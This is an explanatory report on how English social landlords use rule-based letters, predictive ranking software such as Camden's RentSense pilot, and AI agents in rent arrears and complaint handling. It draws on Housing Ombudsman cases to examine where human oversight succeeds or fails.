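# Human oversight of automated rent arrears action and complaint handling

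## How rent arrears and complaints are handled, and where software is used

Rent arrears are rent that a tenant owes but has not paid. In English social housing, where councils and housing associations let homes, usually below market rent, staff pursue arrears through a series of steps that starts with a reminder and can end with eviction by bailiffs. The same landlords run a separate procedure for tenants' complaints. They now use software in both procedures to send reminders, rank accounts, sort incoming messages and draft replies. Staff still make most of the decisions that can lead to eviction or close a complaint. Human oversight here means that a person checks what the software proposes, or makes the decision themselves, before it affects the tenant.

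### From a missed payment to an eviction

A landlord keeps a rent account for each tenancy, recording rent charged and money received, and opens an arrears case when the account shows a debt. The tenant may have done nothing wrong. Universal Credit, the main UK working-age benefit, can include money for rent, but the government pays it monthly in arrears, and new claimants wait five weeks for their first payment. Rent falls due in the meantime, so a tenant who hands over the housing money on the day it arrives can still appear to be in debt for weeks at a time. Landlords call this technical arrears. The Regulator of Social Housing's *Quarterly Survey for Q1* (2026) reports about 7.2 million Universal Credit claimants in England in May 2026, up from 6.7 million a year earlier, though far from all of them rent from a social landlord.

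Woking Borough Council's *What happens if you cannot pay your council home rent* describes a typical sequence. The council first sends a reminder by email, text, phone and letter, asking the tenant to get in touch and agree a payment plan. If the tenant neither replies nor pays, it sends two warning letters in turn, with more calls and a home visit as the last attempt to agree a plan. It then serves a possession notice, which a landlord in England must normally do before asking a court to end a tenancy, and waits at least 28 days before going to court.

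Under Hinckley & Bosworth Borough Council's *Rent arrears and recovery policy*, staff pause legal proceedings against tenants in financial hardship who agree an affordable repayment plan and keep in touch with the rents team. The council has twelve months to start a court claim on the notice, after which the notice lapses and staff must serve another.

What the landlord must prove at the hearing depends on possession law and the type of tenancy. The judge may make an outright possession order, which requires the tenant to leave by a set date, or a suspended order, which lets the tenant stay as long as they pay the rent and a fixed sum towards the arrears. Hinckley & Bosworth asks for a suspended order in most of its cases. The judge can also adjourn the case, and Woking may then return to court within twelve months if the tenant falls behind again.

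If the tenant breaks the terms of an order, the landlord can ask the court for a warrant, which authorises bailiffs to evict the tenant. In Woking, a member of the senior management team must also approve the warrant. According to *Understanding the possession action process*, the government's guide for private landlords, bailiffs usually give at least 14 days' notice of the eviction date. Most private cases don't reach this stage, for instance because the tenant moves out after the hearing. An evicted Woking tenant still owes the rent, court fees and legal costs, and may find it harder to get another council home.

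### From a complaint to the Ombudsman

Landlords handle complaints separately from arrears, though complaints often concern the same rent account. A tenant may dispute the balance, or object to a letter that threatened court action while a benefit claim was pending. The Housing Ombudsman investigates complaints about social landlords in England and can order remedies. Its Complaint Handling Code prescribes the procedure and sets a deadline for each step.

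Staff first decide whether a message is a complaint. A tenant who reports a broken boiler is making a service request, while one who writes that nobody came to mend it is complaining. Staff log the complaint and send an acknowledgement that sets out their understanding of the complaint and what the tenant wants done. An officer investigates and sends a first-stage reply with a decision, the reasons and any remedy on offer. If the tenant is still dissatisfied, someone who did not handle the first stage reviews the case, and the second-stage reply is the landlord's final answer.

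The tenant can then go to the Ombudsman free of charge. The Ombudsman examines the landlord's records and may find maladministration, meaning that the landlord failed to follow the law, its own policy or good practice. "Service failure" is a less serious finding, and "severe maladministration" is the most serious. Remedies include apologies, compensation and orders to change how the landlord works. The investigator often reviews the case long after the event, so a landlord that didn't record why it acted will struggle to defend its decision.

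### Rules, predictions and agents

The oldest software in arrears work applies fixed rules. Someone at the landlord writes a condition and an action, such as "if the balance is above two weeks' rent and there has been no payment for seven days, send letter one", and the program applies the rule to every account. A familiar use is automatic arrears letters, which the London council Haringey has sent. Anyone can read such a rule and check whether the program followed it. But the program ignores anything the condition leaves out, such as an upcoming benefit payment.

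Together Housing, a housing association in the north of England, uses a predictive model that looks for patterns in rent payments and household circumstances to identify tenancies that may be at risk, so that staff can offer help early. In *Which housing associations are leading the way on AI?*, Hearn, who works for the housing associations' trade body, the National Housing Federation, credits this work with savings of over £3m in two years. That figure covers both the model and the support staff gave afterwards, so it is hard to tell how much the prediction itself contributed. A model of this sort will also flag some tenants who would have paid anyway and miss some who will not pay. A mistaken flag matters little if it leads to a friendly call, but much more if it leads to a notice.

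An agent is a language model (software that reads and writes text) that can also act through other systems. Unify's *Catch arrears early, before they escalate* describes an agent for sale to housing associations. The agent monitors rent accounts daily and contacts the tenant within 24 hours of a missed payment. If the tenant responds, it offers repayment plans within the landlord's policy, sets one up, sends reminders before each instalment and adjusts the plan if the tenant's circumstances change. If the tenant does not respond after a set number of attempts, the agent passes the case to an income officer (the member of staff who collects rent) with the contact history, any vulnerability flags and a recommended next action. The page is good evidence of what Unify designed the agent to do. It provides no evidence of how well the agent works, because the landlord in its worked example, "Ashford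 Community Homes", is invented and the results are projections.

In complaint handling, Saxon Weald, another housing association, replaced 18 separate inboxes with one system that reads residents' messages, summarises them, routes them to a team and applies a response target. Staff answered 98% of contacts on time in the first performance report, according to Hearn. This figure measures only speed, so it could be just as high if the system had routed some complaints as service requests, where the tenant gets an answer but no right to a review.

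### Routine steps and material decisions

Steps in arrears and complaint handling can be sorted by their effect on the tenant. A routine step, such as sending a payment reminder, is easily reversed, needs little judgment and leaves the tenant's legal position unchanged. A material decision, such as serving a possession notice or rejecting a complaint, changes the tenant's legal position, home, money or access to redress.

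The size of a debt doesn't reliably show whether an action is routine or material, although landlords do use it as a trigger. Under East Devon District Council's *Corporate Debt policy*, staff serve notice once a tenant owes eight weeks' rent, or four weeks' on a garage. If a tenant who pays £120 a week has just claimed Universal Credit, the account shows a debt of £600 after five weeks. A text message about that debt is still routine, because staff can withdraw it with an apology and it doesn't affect the tenancy. A tenant under a suspended possession order who must pay the rent plus £5 a week, and who misses two of the £5 instalments, is only £10 short. Yet asking the court for a warrant over that £10 is among the most material decisions a landlord makes, because the tenant can lose the home. A program that sent large debts to a person and dealt with small ones by itself would refer the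 text message for review and request the warrant without any.

The notice changes the tenant's position, even though they keep the home for now. Shelter's *Rent arrears possession* explains that tenants can get free legal advice through the government's Housing Loss Prevention Advice Service once they learn that their landlord is seeking possession, for example by receiving a notice.

Under the definitions above, repayment plans are material decisions, at least where legal action depends on them, though they are harder to classify because they look administrative. A plan commits the tenant's money, and at Hinckley & Bosworth an affordable plan keeps the case out of court. Unify's agent sets up plans without an officer. If the software accepts instalments that the tenant cannot keep up, the tenant may default and then receive a notice.

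### Arrears and adoption in 2026

Two sets of current figures for arrears seem to contradict each other. *Council rental arrears up 57% since 2019* (Eichler, 2026) reports research by Access PaySuite, which sent freedom of information requests to 108 councils. The average council was owed £2.96m, up from £1.88m in 2019 and £2.63m in 2025, and 43% of social homes were in rent debt, up from 37% a year earlier. But Housing Today's *More than half of social landlords reported a reduction in rent arrears* gives a median arrears rate of 2.47% at the end of March 2026, the lowest since the series began in 2022, and says arrears fell over the year at 57% of the 161 participating landlords.

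Both figures can be true. Access PaySuite counted the pounds owed to councils, a total that grows as rents rise. The lower figure comes from Housemark, a data company owned by the sector's trade and professional bodies. It is a rate that covers both councils and housing associations and excludes sums in dispute or under review. Access PaySuite is also a payments provider, and its head of product used the findings to argue for earlier intervention, which is something its customers buy software to do. The councils' own answers are still useful, but they do not establish that more tenants are failing to pay, because a count of every household in debt may include technical arrears.

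Most landlords have AI tools, but few have organised their use. *AI access outpaces adoption across social housing*, in Scottish Housing News, reports Housemark research from October 2026 that drew 66 responses. In it, 59% of respondents said that all or most staff had access to AI tools, but only 14% said that more than half of staff used them regularly. Seven respondents had a formal AI strategy, and another 27 were writing one. Part of the obstacle is technical, since an AI agent can do little about arrears if it cannot read the rent account. Porteus (2026), in *From science fiction to science faction*, cites another Housemark result, that 73% said their core housing and business systems gave limited or no support for connecting AI.

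AI is used more often than its results are checked. In Housing LIN's *AI State of the Nation Report* (2026), a survey of specialist and supported housing, eight of 33 respondents had evaluated their use of AI, and five of 40 had involved residents in decisions about it. Most use is for office work. In Disruptive Innovators Network's *Round One Results*, 68% of respondents reported using AI frequently, chiefly to write, summarise and help with administration. These are small surveys of people who chose to answer. Their questions are also about AI, and few housing officers would use that term for a rule that automatically sends a letter, so the surveys probably understate how much arrears work already runs without anyone looking at the individual case.

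### Where practice draws the line

Unify says that officers always handle court proceedings, evictions and legal correspondence. Its agent also never threatens legal action against a tenant whom the landlord has flagged as vulnerable, but this safeguard depends on someone having recorded the flag. Scottish Housing News reports that speakers at Housemark's summit in November 2026 agreed that humans should always remain in control, and that Karen Doran of the Regulator of Social Housing urged landlords to set "red lines" (*Red lines needed to ensure 'inspiring' housing AI innovations continue*).

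The University of York's *Code Encounters* reports, written with colleagues at Bristol, cover tenant referencing in private renting and the affordability checks that social landlords run before a tenancy starts. *Automation hesitancy* (Beer, Wallace and colleagues, 2023), from the same project, analyses 50 interviews with private landlords, letting agents, tenants, referencing firms and others. It describes people who were willing to automate but hesitated to let software make the decision itself. Some did not trust the product yet; one referencing firm automated a step only once it had very high confidence in it, and carried insurance against its own errors. Several feared that software would miss the odd transaction that reveals a problem. Others worried about having to explain a decision to a regulator without fully understanding how the system had reached it. Some of the hesitation was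 habit, which one interviewee called "landlord inertia".

These interviews are about choosing tenants, but the fear of missing an unusual case should weigh more heavily in arrears, where the person affected already lives in the property. The interviews also show how little human review can involve. At one firm, a person reviewed every report, including those of obviously strong applicants, which might take "a minute or two". Another said its process was more than 95% technology, with a very quick human look at borderline cases. By contrast, a third interviewee described a service that looked automated to tenants but had 50 people in a room doing the checking.

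*Aspirations and Applications of AI in Social Housing* (Williams, Shaw and colleagues, 2025), a study sponsored by an IT company, surveyed 220 people and interviewed 50, mostly at English housing associations. Several interviewees insisted that a human should always have the final say. When pressed on how that would work in practice, they could offer few examples, but they kept to their view.

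## Camden's pilot of software that ranks arrears cases

RentSense, which Mobysoft makes and sells to social landlords, analyses tenants' rent payments and gives housing officers a ranked list of arrears cases to follow up. The London borough of Camden tried it in a six-month pilot. In January 2025 Camden Council published a transparency record of the pilot, a standard form in which UK public bodies explain the algorithmic tools they use. The software influences whose accounts officers open each week, before any letters or notices go out. According to Camden, it does not issue these itself.

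Camden's tenants owed nearly £18m in December 2023, the second-highest total in London, and the council's existing housing system gave staff no effective way to decide which accounts to deal with first. Camden Council's *Tenancy Arrears update* (2024) sets out a plan to give faster help to tenants who "can't pay" and to take enforcement action sooner against those who "won't pay". The plan included software to prioritise cases.

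### From the rent account to the officer's list

Every day a Mobysoft tool copies data from Camden's housing system to Mobysoft's servers. It can read the accounts but not change them. The data include the date, amount and type of each payment (such as direct debit, cash or housing benefit), the balance, any repayment arrangement and the arrears action so far. The tool also copies names and contact details, but only so that officers can see them on screen, and the algorithm doesn't use them. Camden sends no data on under-18s and no "special category" data, such as ethnicity or health.

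RentSense then works out how each tenant usually pays. Tenants pay weekly, fortnightly, four-weekly or monthly, sometimes in several parts, so a debt on any one day may reflect only the timing of payments, as with technical arrears. The software checks for a decline from the tenant's usual pattern and predicts who may not pay.

At the start of each week, every officer receives a caseload and a set of actions. Each case comes with a short reason, such as "Arrangement Broken" or "Housing Benefit Has Reduced". The officer is supposed to weigh the recommendation against everything else they know about the tenant before deciding whether to act. They then tick a box, which removes the case from the list, and type their notes into the housing system.

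An officer can check these reasons, because the account shows whether the tenant kept to the arrangement. But if two tenants have both broken an arrangement, the reasons don't explain why one ranks higher than the other. The officer's notes are also in a different system from the list. Unless the officer copies the reason across, the tenant's file may show that someone called but not why.

### What Camden could not find out

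Camden could not learn which features the algorithm considers, how it weights them or how it processes the data. Mobysoft treats all of this as its intellectual property. Camden entered "Unknown (supplier did not share)" under "model version". Without a version number, the council can't tell whether the model ranking tenants changed during the pilot.

Camden did control some of the settings. A landlord can choose the minimum balance that counts as arrears, how much an account should fall each week and which optional rules are switched on. These choices can matter as much as the model. Suppose a tenant's working hours are cut and they pay £30 too little each week. If the minimum balance is £250, the debt won't count as arrears until the ninth week. The council could publish settings like these without disclosing any of Mobysoft's secrets.

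In its list of risks, Camden argued that the lack of knowledge mattered less because the software used only rent data. This is weak reassurance, since payment data can give clues about personal characteristics. For instance, pensioners who need help with rent generally receive housing benefit, while most working-age claimants receive Universal Credit, so the type of payment gives some indication of age.

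The council also planned to test the results. Staff who already had access to its equality data would compare that data with the list of recommended tenants to find groups that appeared unusually often or rarely. Mobysoft would never receive the data. The test is a sensible response to a secret model because staff can run it without knowing how the model works.

The result would be harder to interpret. Suppose disabled people make up 20% of tenants but 30% of the list. The model may be biased, or disabled tenants may fall behind more often, in which case a list with only 20% would leave out people who need help. A better test would check whether, among all tenants who went on to miss rent, the software had listed the same share of disabled tenants as of others.

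Camden would also have to decide whether to use the list to support tenants or to take enforcement action against them. Mobysoft (2026) markets RentSense as a way to support tenants "rather than focus on enforcement action". A council can use the same list to speed up enforcement, and payment records alone don't show whether a tenant is unable or unwilling to pay.

### What "95%" can mean

The only performance figure in Camden's record comes from Mobysoft, which says that "Accuracy is typically 95%+." The company says that it checks every prediction against the next payment cycle and that more than 230 social landlords have validated the accuracy. Its statement doesn't define a correct prediction.

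An invented example shows why the definition matters. Of 10,000 tenants, 500 will miss their rent and 9,500 will pay. If a model is right 95% of the time for both groups, it flags 475 of the tenants who will miss their rent and 475 of those who will pay. An officer who works through all 950 names will find that half of them were going to pay anyway. A program that predicts that everyone will pay is also right 95% of the time, but it identifies none of the 500 tenants who will miss their rent.

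| Model | Flagged, will miss rent | Flagged, will pay | Not flagged, will miss rent | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right 95% of the time in both groups | 475 | 475 | 25 | 95% |
| Finds half of those who will miss rent | 250 | 250 | 250 | 95% |
| Predicts that everyone will pay | 0 | 0 | 500 | 95% |

The same figure would be more impressive if more tenants missed rent. If 2,000 of the 10,000 did, predicting that everyone will pay would be right only 80% of the time. A model that was right 95% of the time, both for tenants who missed rent and for those who paid, would then make 1,900 correct flags and 400 wrong ones. To judge Mobysoft's claim, a landlord would need to know how many tenants missed rent in the tests and how many of those the software had flagged, but Camden's record doesn't include either number.

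Checking predictions against the next payment has another problem, because officers act on the predictions. If an officer calls a flagged tenant and the tenant then pays, the prediction looks wrong even though it was useful.

### Judging a ranking by the help it directs

In *Beyond Eviction Prediction*, Mashiat, DiChristofano and colleagues (2024) tested whether risk scores would help caseworkers reach more people. They used court, census and property records from St. Louis, Missouri, to score rental properties with two or more homes by the risk that a landlord would file for eviction there in the next three months.

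Their main accuracy measure was the "area under the curve", or AUC. This is the probability that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen property where a landlord later filed for eviction than to a randomly chosen property where nobody did. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Landlords filed at about 2–3% of properties in each test period, so a model that predicted no filings anywhere would be at least 96% accurate, but its AUC would be 0.5 because it gives every property the same score. The team's best-performing type of model reached an AUC of 0.76 using past eviction filings alone, 0.84 with neighbourhood data such as incomes and rents, and 0.89 with details of the owners.

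The team then simulated caseworkers making door-to-door visits to offer help, with the same amount of time for each way of choosing properties. Using the full model, caseworkers reached 936 evictions. They reached 863 by visiting every rental property in the neighbourhoods with the most recent filings, and 731 by visiting the properties with the most recent filings. With the model that used only past filings, they reached 677, fewer than with either simple method, though the model's AUC in that period was 0.75. Adding neighbourhood data raised the number to 919, and adding owner details raised it by only 17 more.

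A model can therefore have a respectable AUC and still do worse than a rule staff could apply in a spreadsheet. The equivalent test in Camden would compare RentSense with a simple list, such as the accounts whose balances are rising fastest, by counting how many struggling tenants officers reached with each in the same number of hours. Camden planned to measure how well RentSense worked, but its record doesn't mention such a comparison.

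Even with the full model, the simulated caseworkers visited only properties with medium or high scores. This left out roughly a quarter of the properties where a landlord did file, based on the filing rates that Mashiat and colleagues report. The visits also concentrated on large blocks, which the team warns could leave out some groups of tenants. They also warn of a feedback loop in which visits uncover more cases at a property, which then attracts more visits. The researchers have not used the scores or shared them with their local partners. They had no data on individual tenants' characteristics, which Camden does hold, so it was difficult for them to examine the effect on different social groups.

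### The tenant who is never listed

An officer who opens an account that RentSense listed by mistake can see that nothing is wrong. But the officer has no prompt to open the account of a struggling tenant whom RentSense left out, so that mistake can go unnoticed.

Ordinary rule-based systems make this mistake too. Before the east London landlord Poplar HARCA bought RentSense, its housing system missed cases that needed action. Its rents manager, Dawn Box, said in Bdaily's *Poplar HARCA drives down arrears with RentSense* (2017) that these cases were "simply going into oblivion, as no one was looking at them". The article promotes RentSense, but the problem Box describes can arise with any list. Enfield Council's income manager told Housing Technology that its old system produced several thousand alerts a week, many of which needed no contact.

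Camden's income team manages about 23,000 council tenants' accounts, according to Camden Council's *Leaseholder Services & Housing Income update* (2025). Officers can't study every account each week, so they need a way to select cases, and RentSense may well do this better than the old system did.

Some tenants the software overlooks will miss rent and appear on a later list, but by then their debt will be larger and harder to repay. Mobysoft could count these cases by checking what happened on the accounts it didn't list. Other omissions will never show up in the data, because the model works from payment records, and a tenant who pays the rent by skipping meals or borrowing elsewhere has a perfect one.

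Camden lists wrongful exclusion as a risk, but the only safeguard it names is that Mobysoft checks its forecasts against actual payments. For tenants whom the software wrongly includes, Camden names a second safeguard, which is that an officer makes the decision. An officer who works from the list can't correct omissions because they don't see the tenants left off it.

The council could remedy this at little cost by having officers read a random sample of unlisted accounts. If two out of 100 belonged to tenants in difficulty, the council could estimate that about 400 out of 20,000 unlisted tenants were in difficulty. The estimate would be rough, but it would come from the council's own staff.

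### Is ranking a decision?

Camden says that "there will be no automated decision-making". This is a fair description for tenants on the list, as long as officers use their judgement as the council expects. An officer decides whether to call, and RentSense doesn't start legal action. Camden also recognised that officers might treat a prediction as fact, and planned training and management checks to prevent this.

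The description is less accurate for tenants who are not on the list. In a given week, the software and the council's settings in effect determine that these tenants won't get a call, and no officer has considered them individually. Officers can open any account in the housing system, and tenants can still ring the council. But an officer with a full caseload has little reason to check accounts that aren't on the list, and one of RentSense's selling points is that staff spend less time on them. Officers therefore decide whom to contact from a set of tenants that the software has largely chosen. Whether that counts as an automated decision depends on how data protection law defines human involvement.

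Leaving a tenant off the list for one week is not a material decision, but doing so repeatedly can bring one closer. East Devon's trigger for a notice is eight weeks' arrears, which is £960 for a tenant whose rent is £120 a week. If nobody calls that tenant when they owe £100, they may first speak to an officer when they owe £900.

Camden entered "not applicable" under appeals because RentSense produces a list of people to contact and makes no decisions. A tenant may still have good reason to dispute the information behind a phone call, even though a formal appeal against the call itself would be pointless. If staff post a payment to the wrong account, the "Arrangement Broken" entry is false, and the next officer to read the history may treat the tenant as someone who breaks agreements. That tenant needs a way to find out why the council called and to have the entry corrected.

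An appeal would do little for a tenant who is wrongly left off the list, because they don't know they are missing. They depend on the council to look for omissions. Tenants can complain about how the council handled their account, but they are unlikely to question the ranking unless they know it exists. Camden planned to explain the processing in a privacy notice.

### After the pilot

Camden kept the software. Open Council Network's *Procurement Strategy and Award of Contract for a Landlord Rent Arrears System* (2025), a copy of the council's decision, shows that in April 2025 the director of housing approved a contract with Mobysoft worth £241,894 over up to 18 months. An equality impact assessment accompanied the decision. By July 2026 the council was working on the "renewal and enhancement" of the system, partly to improve its predictions, according to Camden Council's *Insight, Learning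 and Impact Report* (2026). Neither that report nor the housing income update of September 2025 includes an evaluation of the pilot, a result from the bias test or an accuracy figure produced by the council.

Arrears fell from £18m to just over £16m, and 500 fewer tenants were in arrears, according to the income update in the minutes of a September meeting (Camden Council, 2025). Camden Council's *Housing key performance indicators (KPIs)* show that arrears fell further, from 8.2% of the rent roll at the end of 2025 to 5.7% in September 2026, while the number of accounts owing more than £10,000 fell from 284 to 199. Evictions for arrears in the four quarters over this period were 4, 2, 10 and 1, too few to show a trend.

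These figures don't show what RentSense contributed, because Camden changed much else at the same time. It launched a specialist income team in January 2025, brought welfare rights advisers into it, and expanded it from two smaller teams to five in April. The council's account of the improvement in September 2025 describes these changes and doesn't mention RentSense. Separating the effects would require a group of similar rent accounts that officers handled without the software. Total arrears could also fall while some struggling tenants were still missing from the lists.

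Other councils are buying the software. Open Council Network's *Implementation of RentSense Software* (2025) records that Lambeth extended its contract to March 2027 for £736,950, and Bolsover District Council's *Analytical Rent Arrears Software* (2026) records a new two-year contract. A council has most power to demand information before it signs or renews. Councils may soon get help with this. In June, *Information watchdog to publish guidance for councils on procuring AI* (Lepper, 2026) reported that the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, was to publish guidance for public bodies that buy AI tools.

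Stoke-on-Trent, which has 18,000 tenants, announced a more ambitious plan in May 2026. Its software would check payments for early warning signs and rank cases by risk, much as RentSense does, but also automate routine processes. Lepone (2026), in *Stoke-on-Trent explores AI solutions to prevent resident debt*, reports that the council wants officers to spend more time on higher-risk cases. It says that Universal Credit has made rent collection more complex because tenants now make payments that housing benefit used to cover. The purchase was subject to cabinet approval the following week, according to Stoke-on-Trent City Council's *Innovative AI solution set to boost prevention of early rent arrears* (2026).

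If Stoke automates reminders as well as ranking, the risk score could determine whether an officer contacts a tenant or the tenant gets only automated messages. A tenant with a mistakenly low score would then get reminders, which is better than no contact, but might not reach anyone who could ask what had gone wrong.

Stoke Nub News' *Stoke-on-Trent City Council plans to use AI to cut rent arrears* puts the cost at about £210,000 a year and the expected net savings at about £430,000, from higher rent collection, lower provision for bad debts and smaller recharges to the council's general fund. All of these measure the council's finances, so a tenant who keeps paying rent by going without food would count as a success.

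## Haringey's automatic arrears letters

Camden's software left it to officers to contact tenants, but Haringey council's system sent arrears letters automatically. One tenant first complained about these letters eleven months before the council first tried to stop them. The Housing Ombudsman's *Haringey London Borough Council (202442926)* (2025) describes the case and also deals with repairs to the tenant's home.

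### From the first complaint to the hold

The tenant has mental and physical health problems, and carers support him. Universal Credit covered his rent. On 17 June 2024 he complained that the council kept writing to say he was in arrears when he was not. He also said the council had "interfered" with his benefit and blocked his payments, and that the letters were making his disabilities worse.

The council replied on 3 July that his benefit arrived after the rent fell due, so the account showed a debt until the money came in. It also admitted that its staff had mistakenly asked for payments to the council out of his standard allowance, the basic part of Universal Credit that is not meant for rent, and promised to cancel the request. In its second-stage reply on 2 August, the council confirmed that he was not in arrears, offered him £100 and said that a senior manager would monitor the account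 to prevent further changes. The letters continued after this reply.

On 27 February 2025 the tenant complained again, writing that the letters were depressing him so much that he no longer wanted to live. Thirteen days later the council told him that it could not stop the letters because its system sent them automatically. He escalated the complaint the same day and asked the council to credit his account with a month's rent so that it would no longer show a debt. The decision's chronology dates the council's answer about the automatic letters to March 2025, but its assessment places that answer in the August 2024 reply.

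The council's final reply came ten weeks later, on 21 May, when the case was already with the Ombudsman. The council defended the letters, arguing that it was best for residents to learn of arrears as early as possible. But it suspended escalation on his account until July and said it would do its best to delete any letters the system produced. It also offered to apply on his behalf for a discretionary housing payment, which is extra help with housing costs, hoping this would put the account in credit.

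### A debt that returns every month

Technical arrears are easiest to see with monthly rent. Suppose a tenant's rent of £500 falls due on the 1st and the benefit that covers it arrives on the 20th. The account shows a debt of £500 from the 1st until the tenant pays on the 20th. If the system sends a letter to anyone still in debt in the second week, this tenant gets twelve letters a year, even though they owe nothing at the end of each month.

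The pattern can be worse in Haringey because rent is normally due weekly in advance, every Monday, according to Haringey Council's *Housing Income Collection Policy* (2024). The Department for Work and Pensions' *Universal Credit and the patterns of rent balances* (2024) describes a similar case, in which a council tenant with rent of £100 a week moves from housing benefit to Universal Credit. Housing benefit reached the rent account every Monday and cancelled out the charge. Universal Credit arrives as £433.33 a month, and although the tenant pays it over at once, the account is about two and a half weeks' rent in debt on average. The balance varies by up to 1.7 weeks' rent around that average, so on these figures the account stays in debt even just after a payment.

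The mismatch remains even with direct payment to the landlord. According to the government's guide for landlords, *Universal Credit and rented housing*, social landlords receive these payments on a four-weekly cycle, but in only 12 of the 13 cycles each year. The first payment normally takes six to eight weeks to arrive.

Under Haringey Council's *Housing Arrears Policy* (2024), tenants in arrears may also lose the chance to transfer or swap homes, and the council may refuse an estate parking permit to anyone who owes five weeks' rent or £1,000, whichever is lower. The policy does not expressly exempt arrears caused by the timing of benefit payments. In the department's example, the debt peaks at just over four weeks' rent, so a tenant who always pays could exceed the parking limit because of one late benefit payment.

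The council could not safely have ignored every debt on a Universal Credit tenant's account. The Department for Work and Pensions also studied the accounts of tenants at eight social landlords between 2014 and 2019. A year after claiming, tenants owed 5.8 to 6.7 weeks' rent on average, much more than timing alone produces in the department's example. Many had owed money before they claimed.

A better rule would be to check the balance just after the benefit normally arrives. Suppose a second tenant is also charged £500 on the 1st of each month but pays only £450 on the 20th. On the 10th of the second month, the two accounts show similar debts, £500 for the first tenant and £550 for the second. On the 21st, the first tenant owes nothing and the second owes £100, so a letter sent that day would go only to the tenant who is falling behind. The council had the information to do this for the man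 who complained, since its replies explained why his account showed a debt.

### What the procedure required

Haringey's written procedure, dated September 2023, required staff to phone or email the tenant in the first week of arrears, explain the debt, check for benefits such as Universal Credit and ask whether the tenant needed support. The first arrears letter was to follow in the second week if the account was still in debt. The Housing Ombudsman found no evidence that anyone had contacted this tenant before the letter went out.

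A call would have helped him, but it might not have stopped the letter. In the £500 example, an officer who rings on the 3rd can learn everything relevant about the account, but the tenant will still be in debt in the second week because the benefit isn't due until the 20th. The procedure, as the Ombudsman summarises it, has no step for an officer to cancel the letter after finding that a debt is technical, so the council could have followed it fully and still written to him every month.

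Under the procedure, staff were to suspend arrears action indefinitely for a tenant in a mental health crisis when they received an application for "breathing space", a legal scheme that pauses debt recovery. The Ombudsman could not tell how the council decided whether a tenant needed this, and found no evidence that it had considered it for a man who had said he no longer wanted to live. The safeguard is of little use to tenants who are too unwell to apply, unless staff who read such a message know to act on it themselves.

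The council was aware of the wider problem. At meetings in February and May 2024, members of its Resident Voice Board stressed the need to support tenants on Universal Credit. In its arrears policy, approved that October, Haringey Council promised a coordinated approach to these tenants and support for vulnerable tenants "where we have a record of their vulnerability". The council had such a record in this case, but nothing in the decision suggests that the letter system took account of it.

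### The finding and the remedy

The Housing Ombudsman found service failure in the council's handling of the rent account. The council had not always followed its procedure and had not shown that it considered the tenant's vulnerability. It was entitled to tell him about the debt, but should have spoken to him first. The steps it offered in May 2025 were reasonable, and without them the finding would have been maladministration. The Ombudsman said the council should have offered them sooner, since the tenant had first described his distress in June 2024.

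The council had to apologise and pay him £200, less the £100 it had already offered. It also had to confirm to him that it had asked for the change to his benefit to be cancelled, which it had promised to do in July 2024 but gave the Ombudsman no evidence of doing. The benefit error was arguably more serious than the letters because it threatened money he needed to live on, and a member of staff had made it. At the time, claimants had no say before deductions from their benefit began. Garden Court North's *Universal Credit rent deductions scheme declared unlawful by High Court* (2025) reports that in January 2025 the High Court held this unlawful where the deductions were for alleged rent arrears.

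The Ombudsman did not order the council to change its letter system. It accepted that it did not know enough about the software to say whether the council was unable to stop the letters. It recommended only that the council update the tenant on the housing payment and on the new wording. Better wording would help, for instance by explaining that a tenant whose benefit is on its way does not need to do anything. But the decision concerned one person's complaint, and the rule stayed in place for every other tenant with the same payment dates.

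### Stopping the letters for one tenant

Deleting letters by hand is a poor substitute for setting the system not to produce them, because someone must catch each letter after the software creates it and before it goes out. If 500 tenants had accounts like the one in the example, staff would have to find and delete 6,000 letters a year. The housing payment would also have been an odd solution, as it would have used public money to build up credit in the account just to avoid triggering a software rule.

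Wandsworth, another London council, found a simpler way to prevent such letters. The Housing Ombudsman's *London Borough of Wandsworth (202531510)* (2026) concerns a tenant who moved from housing benefit to Universal Credit and began receiving automatic letters in October 2024. In December he told the council that they distressed him. It explained the timing and offered a repayment arrangement, which he declined. The council sent four more letters in March and April and didn't answer two emails in which he asked about the arrears. He complained formally on 2 May 2025. Within ten days the council had put a "suppression code" on his account to prevent letters between benefit payments.

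Wandsworth's code failed once, and a letter went out on 30 June. The council apologised and reinstated the code. The Ombudsman found "reasonable redress", meaning that the landlord had already put its failure right, and ordered nothing further. Wandsworth's code shows that a landlord can buy or configure a system with an exception for one account. Wandsworth may use different software, so this doesn't prove that Haringey could have done the same, but Haringey could have asked its supplier for an exception. The June failure shows why the specification of a hold includes having someone check that the exception is working.

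Both tenants had to make a formal complaint before the council acted on the letters, and Haringey's tenant went through both complaint stages twice. This is a slow way to correct a setting on an account. Complaint staff can explain a letter and apologise for it, but the next one will still go out unless they can change the arrears system or instruct someone who can. Some tenants also complain to the wrong body. In the Local Government and Social Care Ombudsman's *Royal Borough of Kingston upon Thames (25 009 966)* (2025), a council tenant said she received arrears letters every month because Kingston would not align her rent date with her Universal Credit. That ombudsman has no power to investigate complaints about councils as landlords. If her account is right, a new due date would have ended the letters without any change to the software.

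### A call before the letter

Under the procedure at Peabody, a large housing association, staff should call, message or email a tenant as soon as the account falls into arrears, discuss the cause and check what benefits the tenant could get. Once they have called, the system generates the arrears letter automatically. The letter therefore depends on a conversation with the tenant, whereas in Haringey it depended only on the balance. However, the system generates the letter whatever the officer learns from the call. A more useful design would have the officer confirm after the call that the letter should go.

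Peabody didn't follow the procedure in the case described in the Housing Ombudsman's *Peabody Trust (202326137)* (2025). The tenant's account fell into arrears on 15 May 2023, but there was no evidence of any contact until a letter on 26 June. In July, without telling her, Peabody reversed a £545.09 payment it had credited to her by mistake in 2021. It also failed to credit £435 that she had paid without a reference number. Her apparent debt rose to more than £900. She went to the office on 8 August and, according to her, an officer told her that she was £45 in credit. Six days later Peabody wrote that she owed £925.21 and had not responded to previous contact.

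Peabody had no notes of that meeting and no call logs from May 2023 to March 2024, a gap it blamed on a change of phone system. Before a landlord sends a letter that depends on an earlier call, or tells a tenant she has not been in touch, it needs a reliable record of its calls and of everything she has said. The Ombudsman found maladministration and set compensation for the rent account failures at £420, including £300 that Peabody had already offered.

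### Early warning and its cost

One of Peabody's failures was warning the tenant too late. This supports Haringey's argument for automatic letters, because software contacts every tenant on time, including those a busy officer would not reach for weeks. Some tenants don't know they have missed a payment, for example because a direct debit has failed. Arrears at Stonewater, a housing association, fell from 5.47% to 3.63% in three years. In Inside Housing's *What is behind the fall in rent arrears*, Stonewater said that automation had been "fundamental" and that a simple reminder was enough for some tenants. Its system sorts tenants so that others get different treatment.

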